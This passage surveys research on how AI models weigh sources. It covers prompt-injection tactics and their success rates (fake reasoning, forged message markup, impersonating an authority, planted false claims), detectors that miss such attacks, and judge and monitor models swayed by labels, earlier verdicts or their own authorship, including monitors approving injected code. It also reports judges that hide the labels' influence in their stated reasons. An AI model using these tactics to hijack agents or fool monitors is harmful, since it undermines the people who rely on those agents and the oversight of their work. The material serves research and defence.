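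The differences within a row conflict with the simplest version of the theory, in which role confusion is the whole mechanism and the probe measures it perfectly. If that version were right, the declared role would make no difference at a given score. Either the probe misses part of the confusion, or the model also treats the declaration as a true claim.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 95% interval for naming the user instead of the assistant runs from 1.1 to 4.8 times the odds. The trials also used only gpt-oss-20b, which was much easier to hijack with ordinary commands than the other models. The regression has no category for an administrator, an expert or another AI agent. "Assistant" is the model's own role, so the result for that category doesn't show how well a command would work if it claimed to come from another agent.

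### What worked in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

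The researchers used language models to sort the attempts into overlapping strategies, with about four strategies per attempt. The table shows some of them.

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake model reasoning | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Fake message boundaries and markup | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Fake user and assistant messages | 56,909 | 3.7% |
| Fake tool or service output | 38,100 | 3.7% |
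| Fake system prompt | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| False claims that others approve | 15,137 | 3.5% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Changing the meaning of words | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Impersonation appeared in 41% of attempts. If the strategy counts cover the same attempts as the overall total, the other 59% succeeded about 3.0% of the time, 0.4 percentage points less than attempts that used impersonation. This difference is small, and impersonation may not have caused it.

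Forgeries of a conversation's structure did slightly better than impersonation, and fake reasoning did best, as role confusion would predict. The researchers also reran up to 2,679 successful attacks on each of the 13 models and two others, including the model each attack had originally succeeded against. In these reruns, fake markup and fake messages were among the three best strategies, succeeding around 30% of the time, while fake reasoning succeeded 27% of the time. The most widely reusable group of attacks presented its commands as coming from a control layer above the conversation. Nearly identical versions worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

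However, these rates aren't enough to rank the strategies by effect. Participants chose their own targets and tactics, and the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts. If they often tried impersonation in the hardest scenarios, its success rate would look too low. An attack that combined impersonation with fake markup also counted in both rows. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, which could have changed how well fake reasoning worked.

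### Four framings, twenty trials each

A controlled comparison avoids the problem of attackers choosing their own tactics. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks and planted a command in the output of the first tool it was expected to use. Each task had the same harmful goal in four framings: the command presented as an official notice (authority), the command with a claim that obeying would benefit the user (helpful), the command with a claim that the agent was now in a different mode (persona), and the command alone (neutral).

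| Framing | Successes out of 20 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 15 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Authority | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Helpful | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Neutral | 5 | 25% | 11–47% |

Twenty trials per framing are too few to establish whether authority works better than a neutral command. The 35-point gap has a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rashidi calculates that 28 trials per framing would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. By the same formula, it would take about 150 trials to separate authority from persona, and about 1,500 to separate it from helpfulness.

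Rashidi concludes that no pair of framings differed significantly, but compares only the authority framing with each of the others. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.004 for persona against neutral, which would remain significant after correction for all six comparisons. The framing of a command therefore probably mattered for this model, but the clearest evidence comes from the persona framing, which cited no authority.

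Even a larger study with these messages wouldn't isolate the effect of authority, because the official notices also sounded urgent. An experiment would need to add only a claimed speaker to the neutral command and include a control message of the same length that named nobody.

The effect may also have weakened in more resistant models. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the 20 commands framed with authority, but in nine of those trials it used no tools and so never saw the command. It resisted in the other 11, but so few trials can't rule out a true success rate as high as about a quarter.

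### A false claim needs no command

Planted text can do harm without giving an order, because an agent may believe a false claim in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the agent finds a stranger's email that demands immediate payment and gives a false account number for the supplier. The agent may ignore the demand but still use the false number when it pays the invoice.

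Whether a false claim counts as an attack depends partly on who makes it. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a piece of text by what its owner is entitled to claim or decide. A job applicant can describe their own skills in a résumé, so even an exaggerated description is ordinary data manipulation. An instruction to hire the applicant is an injection. A false statement that the personnel department has approved the hire is also an injection, even though it contains no instruction, because the applicant has no right to speak for that department.

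The false approval borrows authority the same way the false administrator who asked for a token did. If the agent's rule is to send an offer once the department approves, it will send the offer if it believes the statement.

Wang and colleagues used their rule to build 183 attacks from three existing sets of agent tasks, and let another model revise the planted text up to 12 times. Attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take, for example by changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better than some other models, but more than 20% of attacks succeeded against them. The planted text could use commands, claims or both, so these figures don't measure how often the models failed because they accepted a false claim.

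*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) provides more direct evidence that models notice the two kinds of text at different rates. It classified how GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to planted content that they could see. GLM-5 followed the content 12.9% of the time and Sonnet 12.0%. Both models flagged content as manipulative most often when it targeted their objective (37.5% for GLM-5 and 69.2% for Sonnet) and least often when it misstated the situation or what they had observed. A model can act correctly without flagging anything, so flagging rates measure awareness more than resistance.

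### Defences that look for instructions

An agent can ignore every order in a tool's output, but most tasks require it to believe some of the claims there.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that many defences assume an injection is an instruction, which they then try to isolate or detect. One detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the incoming text stops the model from following it. A false statement alone gives the model no competing instruction, so the detector raises no alarm.

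Detectors can also miss authority claims in messages that do make requests. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested detectors from Meta on 8,400 professional emails, written in pairs that differed by one clause, which asserted authority in one email and was neutral in the other. Prompt Guard 2 distinguished them with an AUC of 0.59, close to guessing. The task is hard partly because real managers also assert authority in emails. Whether the assertion is legitimate depends on who sent the email and what the user has allowed the agent to do, and the text alone may not show either.

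Reminding a model of its task can make it less likely to follow planted content without making it more likely to flag the manipulation. One such defence, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted content. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, sandwiching cut the share of cases in which Sonnet followed planted content from 12.0% to 5.4%. But Sonnet also flagged manipulation less often, and the share of cases in which it showed no visible reaction rose from 43.4% to 71.0%. A user would then be less likely to learn that someone had tampered with the agent's sources.

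Training could in principle address both failures. *RAISED* (2026) trains a model to respond to an injected context as the original model would respond to the clean version. That target is the same whether the planted text is a command or a claim, so the method might extend to false claims if the training examples included them. The model would still have to learn which statements to disregard without losing its ability to learn from true ones.

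### How much harm do bare claims do?

The evidence is mixed on whether claims can steer a model without a command. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) cites a finding by Caville and colleagues that plain statements influenced answers more than planted instructions did when the retrieved sources stayed the same. It also cites work in which a single polluted page shifted up to 27% of shopping recommendations to an invented product. But *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments saying that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

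One possible reason for the difference is that a code reviewer can check the claim against the code, while a shopping assistant may have little besides the page to check it against. This would fit the earlier finding that sources matter most on questions a model can't answer alone. The experiments also differ in their models and tasks, so the explanation needs a direct test.

False statements can persist if an agent saves them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) put plainly worded falsehoods, with no instructions, into an agent's long-term memory. Without a defence, the memory lost 65% of its value to the agent. Only part of that loss came from the model adopting the false answers. The rest may have come from false entries displacing useful ones among the records the agent retrieved, which would do damage even if the model adopted none of the falsehoods.

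An experiment could measure obedience and belief separately by planting a command, a false claim, both or neither. It would record whether the agent carried out the command and whether the false claim affected its answer or its work on the user's task. Some trials would attribute the claim to a human authority, some to another AI and some to nobody, to test whether a source label makes the agent more likely to believe the claim even when it refuses to obey the command.

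## How do source labels affect models that review other models' work?

Judge models tend to rate work higher when it is labeled as a human expert's than when it is labeled as another AI's, but the gap varies greatly between tasks. Seeing an earlier verdict, or reading the work as part of its own conversation, can also distort a judge's review. Hiding this information makes judges more independent, but it also removes evidence about who tends to be right.

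A simple oversight pipeline has three steps:

1. A model produces a piece of work, such as a code patch.
2. A judge model reads the work and gives a score or verdict, usually with reasons.
3. A person or a third model reads the verdict and decides whether to use the work, reject it or send it back.

Source labels can appear at every step of a review. The application may tell the reviewing model who wrote the work, or place the work in the conversation as if that model had written it. After a revision, the prompt may still contain the old score when the model reads the new version. Whoever makes the final decision may also see who gave each verdict.

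### One statement, ten sources

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested source labels attached to the work being judged. Four models each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 disputed topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. All four then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others credited the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, an LLM, or one of the four models by name.

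With no source named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. The table shows how two of the labels changed agreement.

| Rater | "An LLM", all topics | "A person from China", international politics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53% | −24.43% |
| Grok 2 | −0.34% | −14.22% |
| Mistral | −0.85% | −4.51% (not significant) |
| o3-mini | +0.60% | −2.64% |

The LLM label had very little effect. In the three models that agreed less under that label, the label "a person" also lowered agreement slightly, so the gap between human and AI authors was even smaller. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary for the public, Spitale calls the result a "built-in distrust" of machine-generated content. That is a strong phrase for a difference of less than 1%, which would change a decision only on borderline work. However, models had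 written every statement, so the raters may have recognised machine prose under any label.

The Chinese label mattered much more, at least on some topics. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement on universal healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was labeled American.

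Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether a statement fitted the views associated with its stated author. This explains the results better than a uniform bias against Chinese people would, since DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when they were attributed to a Chinese person. Judging statements this way is still a serious fault in a reviewer, because an opinion's soundness doesn't depend on whether it is typical of its author.

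Most average agreement levels stayed high when sources were labeled, and the complete reversals occurred on individual statements. Agreement could also be low when the source was hidden. For example, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements on Taiwan was only 56%.

### Experts, machines and footnotes

Labels can influence a judge more when it has to choose between two pieces of work. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. They labelled one item in each pair as human-written and the other as LLM-written, then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices changed.

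The human label raised a story's chance of winning by between 7 percentage points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 45 points (Gemma 3 27B), depending on the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 3 shifted by only 6 or 7 points when judging factual answers. Judges probably rely more on labels when quality is a matter of taste.

GPT-4o also compared labelled factual answers with answers from "an unknown source". The expert label shifted verdicts in an answer's favour by 18 points, the human label by 7 and the LLM label by 4. With 100 pairs, a 4-point shift could come from four changed verdicts, so the LLM label's advantage over an unknown source could be chance. The expert label's advantage is much less likely to be. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported the same order of labels with GPT-4o and a Gemini judge.

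The judges mentioned these labels in no more than 2% of their written reasons, so a person who read only those reasons would think the judges had based their verdicts on quality.

The specific AI model named as a text's source can also affect its scores. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that the label "Claude" raised a text's scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it.

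Citations in the work itself can also make it seem authoritative. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in 220,564 prompts. Both kinds of citation raised hallucination rates in seven models. Fabricated citations did the most harm when the claim was true, raising the rate by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited journal had little effect.

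Simple deference doesn't explain that pattern, because a model that deferred to a citation for a true claim would correctly accept the claim. Perhaps some models noticed that the citation was fake and wrongly rejected the claim.

To test judge models on fake citations, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a model to add invented studies and scholarly language to wrong answers, while rewriting the correct answers to sound casual and hesitant. A judge that prefers the wrong answer might therefore be responding to the citations, the confident tone or the other answer's hesitation.

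### Reviewing one's own work

Models acting as judges often score their own work above other models' work, but their work may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list. Each model made 30 selections of 20 ingredients, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7.

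Without labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points above the others, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. These gaps mostly reflected how good the selections were. The average preference for a judge's own work was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's severity and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

The researchers then matched selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely.

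| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the true source had almost no effect. The experiment had no human label, so it can't show whether judges marked down the other selections because a machine had made them or just because someone else had.

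The result in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is fairly close to the one above, although the two seem to disagree. The study tested ten models as monitors, which check actions for mistakes or danger, and found that stating who wrote a piece of code barely changed its score. Scores under different statements typically lay within 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, or 5% of its range, while the 0.4 points above are about 7% of the range from 1 to 7.

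The layout of the conversation had a much larger effect. A model ranked working patches above failing ones 99% of the time when it judged them in a new conversation, 92% when it had written the patch in its previous message, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In one setting, judging its own earlier message made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted command. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

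Patches from another model mostly didn't have this effect, even when the researchers placed them in the judge's earlier message. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem. Moving the work to a new conversation largely avoids it, even if the author's name stays visible.

### When an earlier verdict is in the prompt

An earlier score can keep a reviewer from giving a fresh opinion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLM judges to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and gave its attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

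Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The effect was also weak on code reviews, perhaps because judges can check code against clearer standards.

In a closer analysis of GPT-4.1, adding the information had a marked effect, but changing the prior score made little further difference. Every prior score was a fail, so the model may have been responding to the rejection itself. A rejection is a reason to look carefully for remaining faults, but this one concerned an earlier version, and the author might have fixed the faults since. The prompt also changed more than the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the score's effect.

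Earlier verdicts also caused the judge to make errors on a company's human-labelled classification data. They prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.2% of correct judgements to the wrong label the researchers planted. Telling the judge to ignore the information improved accuracy on the company's data but didn't reduce the total effect on scores.

Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't vary who had given the earlier score, but Bajaj and Tiganj's quiz results give an idea of how much that could matter. The rate of following nine mistaken experts was 36.5%, compared with 16% for nine mistaken LLMs. At those rates, a second reviewer checking 1,000 wrong first verdicts would let 365 through if they were labeled as an expert's, but 160 if they were labeled as an LLM's.

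These rates come from yes/no reading questions, not a real pipeline. A real reviewer would usually see one verdict with reasons instead of nine bare answers, and it might be able to test the work. The tested models also got 10% to 12% of questions wrong when no source was given, so a reviewer would probably have missed about 110 of the 1,000 errors anyway.

### Why several reviewers make the same mistake

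Adding reviewers helps less if they see one another's verdicts. If three independent reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority verdict is wrong 10.4% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority verdict is wrong 20% of the time.

Models copy one another to some extent. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked models 3,299 multiple-choice questions, each after six scripted agents had given the same answer. When the six were wrong, five large models abandoned an average of 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The rate rose to 31.3% when the agents had answered earlier questions correctly. A reviewer with a good record may therefore do more damage when it makes a mistake.

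A reviewer can also overreact to other agents' past mistakes. When the six agents had been wrong before but were now right, the five models gave a wrong answer to 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. If the models had ignored the agents, they would have kept their correct answers.

Earlier work helps explain which mistakes spread. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that four small model families conformed more when the majority was larger and when they were less confident in their own answers. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. Models therefore rely on one another most for hard questions, as they do with other sources, and earlier reviewers are also most likely to be wrong on those questions.

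Repeated agreement seems to cause much of this effect. When the other participants gave a variety of wrong answers, Llama's accuracy hardly fell. One dissenter also reduced conformity, even if the dissenter was also wrong. But Weng and colleagues found that a single dissenter made Qwen2 72B more likely to follow a group with a good record.

Asking models to check their answers again had mixed results too. When the group had been right before, it cut Llama 3 70B's rate of switching to the wrong answer from 44% to 23%, but raised Qwen2 72B's from 31% to 45%. Researchers asked Qwen about 260 answers that had moved towards the group's or away from its own correct one, and it denied being influenced in 253 of them. A model's statement that it wasn't influenced is therefore poor evidence that it reviewed the work independently.

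Reviewers can make the same errors even when they don't see one another's verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of the wrong verdicts that another judging model had given on a medical benchmark, about twice the baseline of 27.5%. In the main comparison, the panel's median verdict never beat the best single judge, although the researchers chose that judge after seeing the results.

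### Should reviewers work blind?

The case for blind review depends partly on what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose a first reviewer checks 10,000 pieces of work and gets 1,000 wrong. Working alone, a second reviewer is wrong 11% of the time, independently of the first. If it sees the first verdict labeled as an expert's, it repeats 36.5% of the mistakes, as in the quiz, and we assume it disputes only 2% of the correct verdicts.

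| | Second reviewer works blind | It sees an expert verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it repeats | 110 | 365 |
| Correct verdicts it disputes | 990 | 180 |
| Wrong results if its verdict is final | 1,100 | 545 |
| Disagreements for a person to settle | 1,880 | 815 |
| Wrong results if the person settles them all correctly | 110 | 365 |

Showing the second reviewer the first verdict halves the number of errors if the second verdict is final, because the first reviewer is usually right. If disagreements go to a competent person instead, blind review is much more accurate, but that person has to read more than twice as many cases. The 2% is an assumption, and the 110 would be higher if the reviewers shared blind spots. The example still shows that a label can improve a reviewer's accuracy while making it worse at catching someone else's mistakes.

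Weng and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. Six correct agents raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points, and six wrong ones lowered it by 17.5. Seeing the group's answer therefore helps on average if the group is right more than about 52% of the time. Competent reviewers who all agree should easily exceed that rate.

Hiding names may help more than it hurts in debates between models. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found that anonymizing responses generally reduced changes from right to wrong answers more than changes from wrong to right. The effect of identity also built up over successive rounds and could grow with more participants.

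Removing a name doesn't remove every sign of who produced the work. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, a simple classifier was right 51% of the time about which of the ten models had made a selection, even though the selections contained no original writing. The judges may also have been able to recognise their own choices, but they showed no general preference for them until the labels appeared. Blind review also leaves fake citations in place, so a reviewer still has to check whether the cited studies exist.

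Some labels give a reviewer information it needs. If the agent that wrote a code patch had just read an untrusted web page, the reviewer has good reason to check whether a command planted in the page affected the patch. An author's nationality, however, has no bearing on whether the patch works. A developer could therefore hide the author's identity and still tell the reviewer which outside material went into the work.

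A pipeline could also have the reviewer record a verdict without seeing the source label, then show the person who makes the final decision who wrote the work and how reliable each reviewer has been. The University of Zurich suggests running an evaluation both with and without the source. If the verdict changes, the label may be the cause, but ruling out random variation would require repeated runs under each condition.

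## Can models learn to weigh sources by their record instead of their label?

Models can learn to do this to some extent. They can use a source's record when the prompt lays it out, and training has made small models better at this. They do much worse when they have to judge a source by its name, and telling them to ignore the name has had little effect. Even a good record may not apply to a new subject, and an impostor can take advantage of it by using the source's name.

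### Telling a model to ignore the source

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models from six providers choose between news stories, research papers and online sellers. In the controlled tests, the options had the same meaning but different source names, so a consistent preference had to come from the name.

Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision.

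The researchers then used real articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model read three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and picked one. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models tended to follow the names, picking right-leaning articles that appeared under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

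Instructions worked better when they told the model what to look for. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. A model can follow that instruction by comparing prices, but to ignore a source's name, it may have to recognise how the name has already affected its judgement, which is probably harder.

### Better products from less favoured websites

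In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran their own web searches. They gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers, and compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model preferred some websites and avoided others.

These preferences often outweighed quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which the agent selected only one item and one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model avoided, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they chose the worse item 2% of the time. Another language model had judged which requirements each item met, so the items could have differed in ways it missed. But when the researchers swapped only the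 site names, the same item did better under the preferred name in every model and domain.

Song and colleagues suspected that agents guess missing details, such as a price, from a site's reputation. They tested three remedies on pairs of equally suitable products. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred site's product, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both products | Told that the site has no relation to price | Told that the other retailer is usually cheap |
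|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped every model, though it helped Qwen only slightly. Telling models that the site was irrelevant had almost no effect, as in the news experiment. The last remedy also helped every model, but it replaces one unsupported assumption with another, which would mislead an agent whenever the other retailer was expensive. A developer would also need to know beforehand which retailer the model avoids.

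Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with the name of an invented website. When one site's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that site 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the name was on the better product half the time, they showed no preference. Models chose Amazon over three rivals 54% to 63% of the time before the same balanced training, and 50% to 52% of the time after it.

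The models trained on the 80% pairs learned something true about the site's record but applied it to products where it made no difference. Balanced training instead teaches a model that site names carry no information, which would be a mistake if one site really did sell worse products.

### Misjudging a source or not using the judgement

A model that trusts an unreliable website may have misjudged the site, or it may have judged the site correctly and then failed to act on that judgement. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) designed the Learn2Discern benchmark, which can separate these two failures.

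The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans held some view in 1973. They then told each model that a named news site had given a particular figure, and the model answered again. The site's figure was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the correct one. Each of the 132 sites had a reliability score that combined ratings from several organisations.

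When two sites gave the same figure for the same question, models shifted their answers further for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. A site's popularity influenced them slightly more than its reliability, but neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at telling helpful figures from harmful ones, but were not generally better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

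To find out why, the researchers told models to rate each site's reliability before answering again, and to change their answers more for reliable sites. They then calculated three correlations.

| Compared quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's rating of a site and the site's external score | 0.41 |
| The size of the model's change and its own rating | 0.46 |
| The size of the model's change and the external score | 0.09 |

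The first row measures how well models judge reliability, and the second measures how well they use those judgements. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the models' ratings as moderately accurate and think the larger problem is that the models make little use of them.

The evidence for the second failure is weaker than it looks, because how much a model changes its answer also depends on the question. Suppose a model rates two sites equally and moves its answer halfway to each site's figure. The change might be 2 on a question about percentages and 2,000 on a question about incomes, so even a model that used its ratings perfectly would score below 1. Dividing each change by the gap between the model's first answer and the site's figure would give a fairer measure. The coin-toss result doesn't have this problem, since it compares changes on the same question.

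Models might also have ignored reliability because they doubted that the site had given the figure. The researchers tested this on two models by stating in the prompt that the model had searched the web and verified what the site said, but this made no significant difference.

### Training a model to use its peers' past answers

A source's name is little help to a model that has no other information about the source. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a history of how their peers had answered five earlier questions.

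The researchers first gave small models two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and rewarded the models for correct final answers. Qwen 2.5 3B reached 86.5% on mathematics problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. The researchers then switched the peers on the test question, so the one with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record should have done far worse, but Qwen still scored 81.1%. It had apparently learned to judge the current explanations and mostly ignore the history. When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7%.

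Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two steps:

1. The model reads only the history and names the most trustworthy peer. During training, it earns a reward for naming the right one.
2. The model reads its own conclusion from the first step, the new question and the peers' new answers. It earns a separate reward for answering correctly.

Hiding the new question in the first step stops the model from naming whichever peer sounds most convincing on that question. Hiding it matters because adding the reward for naming a peer to ordinary one-step training lowered Qwen's mathematics score from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave only answers. The next table compares the methods on the same small model.

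| Task and what peers provided | One step | Two steps, rewarded only for the final answer | Two steps, also rewarded for naming the reliable peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Coding, answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Coding, with reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

In a harder test, one peer was always right and three others argued for wrong answers. Larger models used the two steps without extra training. On 90 difficult exam questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 87.8% to 98.9%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 82.2% to 87.8%. The lower scores come from runs in which the models saw no history, so the gains reflect both the record and the two steps.

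The records were also unusually clear, since five questions easily separate a peer that is always right from one that is always wrong. But a peer that is right 70% of the time would match or beat one that is right 90% of the time in about a third of five-question histories. Zhou and colleagues also define the history as past questions and answers, without an answer key, so a model that can't work out which past answers were right can't use them to judge a peer's reliability.

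The prompts called the peers "players", so this experiment doesn't show whether a good record can outweigh a label such as "expert" or "AI". Bo, Mok and Anderson's betting experiment comes closer to showing this, because the newer models usually bet on the more accurate predictor, whether it was a human expert or an algorithm.

### How far should a good record carry?

A source can be reliable on one subject and ignorant of another. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested how far six models extend a source's record on one subject to others. The prompt described an invented village where two people forecast the river level, with a log showing that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each forecaster then endorsed explanations of village events, some natural and some spiritual. For example, a recurring fever might come from conditions in the goat pens or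 from spirits of the burial ground.

The table shows how many more points out of 100 a model gave a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

| Model | New river forecast | Other facts about the river | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | – | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
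| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for the first column. If a new forecast has a 50% chance of being right before anyone endorses it, the better forecaster's endorsement should raise that chance to about 90%, and the other forecaster's should leave it at 50%. That is a gap of 40 points, or about 36 after allowing for the short record. Sonnet and Qwen came close to this gap, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record about half the weight they should have.

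Five models used a source's record when rating its claims about natural causes, but hardly at all for claims about spiritual ones. They already rated the spiritual claims so low that an endorsement might have made little difference. Guan therefore asked the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, which raised those ratings. The gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, shrank in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen.

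The results for natural causes may be more worrying. Skill at predicting a river's level is little evidence of knowing what causes a fever, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the better forecaster as much extra credit on natural causes as on new river forecasts. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the task had no true answers for these causes and a good forecaster might be a careful observer in general. But if models treat other agents the same way, they could trust an agent too much on legal questions because of its good record in arithmetic.

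The forecaster's explanation also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, all six models gave the record less weight on questions about natural causes, even though the log was the same.

### Checking the sender outside the model

A source's record helps a model judge a message only if that source sent it. A label can't establish this, because an impostor can type "verified message from the research agent" and add a false list of past successes.

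Names are also a poor way to check a source. Khan and colleagues found that models usually give similar weight to a source's different names and web addresses when these look alike, which the researchers warn impostors could exploit. Models can also fail to recognise a genuine source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its account name on X.

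A program outside the model can check the sender with a digital signature. Each agent's software uses its own secret key to compute a code from every message it sends, and the receiving software tests that code with the matching public key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid code, and changing even one character of the message makes its code invalid.

The software can then discard messages that fail the test. For the rest, it can look up the sender's record and permissions and give the model that information through a channel the sender can't write to. It can also enforce some permissions itself, whatever the model decides, for example by blocking a payment the sender has no right to request.

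This prevents forged identities as long as the keys stay secret, but a verified sender, such as a doctor who has logged in properly, can still be wrong. An agent that has obeyed a command planted in a web page will send its next message with a valid signature, and a good record will make that message more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer that has earned trust may later fail or become compromised.

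### Rejecting false claims without losing true ones

Any remedy has to make the model reject false claims from a trusted source while still accepting true ones. A model that ignored every source would never accept a source's false claims, but it wouldn't accept the true ones either. Removing an authority direction made models follow wrong sources less often, but Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether those models could still learn from right ones.

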